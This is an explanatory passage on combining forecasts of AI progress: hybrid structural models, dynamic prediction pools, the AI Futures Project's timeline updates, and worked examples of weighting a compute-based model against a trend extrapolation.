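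Forecasters can also use the hybrid to answer what-if questions. Using only data up to 1979, Del Negro and Schorfheide predicted how a central bank that reacted more strongly to inflation would affect the economy. The predicted variability of inflation fell to about its actual later level, but the method did not predict the fall in the variability of output growth. This wasn't a true forecast, because they took the size of the policy change from research on the later period. They also had to assume that the data's corrections to the structural model would remain valid under the new policy.

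### Letting the weights change

The best method may also change over time. A prediction pool is a weighted average of several models' probability distributions for the same outcome. A dynamic pool shifts weight towards models that have recently given more probability to what happened.

Suppose a trend predicts that an index will rise by 14 points next year, with a standard deviation of 3, while a chain predicts 8, with a standard deviation of 4. Each starts with half the weight. If the index then rises by 9, the chain gave that outcome 2.9 times as much probability density as the trend did, so Bayes' rule raises the chain's weight to 74%. A dynamic pool also gives older evidence less weight, so the trend can regain weight if it starts to predict better.

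Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2016), in *Dynamic prediction pools*, applied the idea to two structural models of the US economy from 1992 to 2011. One included financial frictions, such as obstacles to borrowing. It forecast better than the other in periods of financial distress and worse in calm ones, so the weights changed considerably. Because both models were structural, the experiment supports changing the weights over time but doesn't test combining a structural model with a trend.

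*Forecast combinations* reports that updating the weights over time helps when the relation between forecasts and outcomes shifts, but works poorly when that relation is stable, because recent errors are a noisy guide to which forecast is better. With one new observation a year, an AI forecaster could easily mistake luck for skill. The review also cites an example in which a forecast that had seemed to add nothing became the best one after a sudden shift. A compute model that adds little while compute grows steadily may therefore still be worth including with a small weight.

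### AI forecasts that already mix methods

The AI Futures Project's model, described in the previous section, is a hybrid because it uses observed trends to set the parameters of a structural model. It originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two alternatives to time horizons: the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Each forecaster combines the results of the three versions using their own weights, then adjusts the combined result by judgment.

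In a simplified version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when an automated coder arrived. Uplift minus 1 would then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, the growth would take 15 months.

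Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three versions gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three use the same structural model and the same person chose their parameters. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their choices.

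The record of the judgmental adjustments is also unclear. An earlier model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, moved it to 2030. In August 2026 Lifland thought the adjustment had been right. By November the whole group expected an AI that could replace human researchers in 2027, which made the adjustment look like a mistake. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that modelling plus intuition is better than intuition alone, which is plausible but untested for these forecasts.

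Nobody can yet score the forecast dates, because the milestones haven't arrived. The closest available test is the AI-driven speed-up of November, which the model failed to predict. That was a bad miss, even though the speed-up is itself an estimate. The group also grades *AI 2027*, its earlier scenario of rapid progress, and the result depends on what it measures. In August it judged that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

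Benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025 allow a small test of averaging. One set comes from the date-based curves of Pimpale and colleagues, and the other from a survey of 421 people that Epoch AI analysed.

| | Fitted curve | Survey median | Average of the two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 64% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 1.13 |

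The average is worse than the better forecast on all three benchmarks, because the curves and the people were wrong in the same direction each time. These results show how easily two different methods can share an error, but three benchmarks are too few to show that averaging fails in general, and neither forecast was a compute chain.

### Weighting a compute chain against a trend

The following suggestions are inferences that nobody has tested on AI forecasts. If a compute model and a direct extension of the scores have similar track records, or almost none, equal weights are a reasonable start. The forecaster can then adjust the weights for the forecast horizon and for how stable compute growth is likely to be.

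Suppose a trend in a capability index has an error of 3 points from ordinary scatter, plus 2 points a year from uncertain growth if compute keeps growing steadily, or 5 points a year if compute growth may change sharply. Suppose also that a chain has an error of 6 points from its links and from hidden inputs, plus 3 points a year from uncertain algorithmic progress. If the errors are independent, the best weights on the chain are as follows.

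| | Six months ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth is steady | 21% | 28% |
| Compute growth may change sharply | 29% | 67% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold whenever the main risk to the trend is a change in compute. Giving the chain extra weight helps only if the forecaster can see the change coming, for instance from chip orders or a new law. Evidence from economics partly supports the pattern. Del Negro and Schorfheide found that theory helped more at long horizons, while Gürkaynak and colleagues found the same for output growth but the opposite for inflation.

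Averaging the two forecasts is the wrong method for a what-if question. Suppose the trend predicts a gain of 14 points next year, while the chain predicts 10 if compute grows as usual and 4 if a treaty freezes it. The trend's forecast stays at 14 either way, so the equal average falls only from 12 to 9, which halves the treaty's estimated effect for no good reason. A better method is to take the baseline from the trend and the effect from the chain. Subtracting the chain's 6-point loss from 14 leaves 8 points, while reducing 14 by the same 60% leaves 5.6. The forecaster has to decide which correction is more plausible, and could report both.

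A large gap between the two forecasts is useful because it suggests that at least one method leaves something out. Errors the methods share cancel out when one forecast is subtracted from the other. With the earlier standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.50 if the errors are independent and 0.36 if they correlate at 0.5. A gap of 0.8 is therefore more surprising when the errors are correlated, even though averaging the forecasts helps less in that case.

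If scores rise faster than the chain predicts, algorithms may be improving faster than assumed, or developers may be using compute that the forecaster hasn't counted. If scores rise more slowly, the benchmark may be near its ceiling, or the link from loss to score may have changed. For example, when the loss of OpenAI's models fell recently, the chain fitted to earlier data would have predicted that the index would gain 99 points a year, but it was still rising by 14. Averaging the two figures gives about 57, which is about four times the actual rise. Checking each link would have shown that the loss forecast was fine and that the relation between loss and capability had changed.
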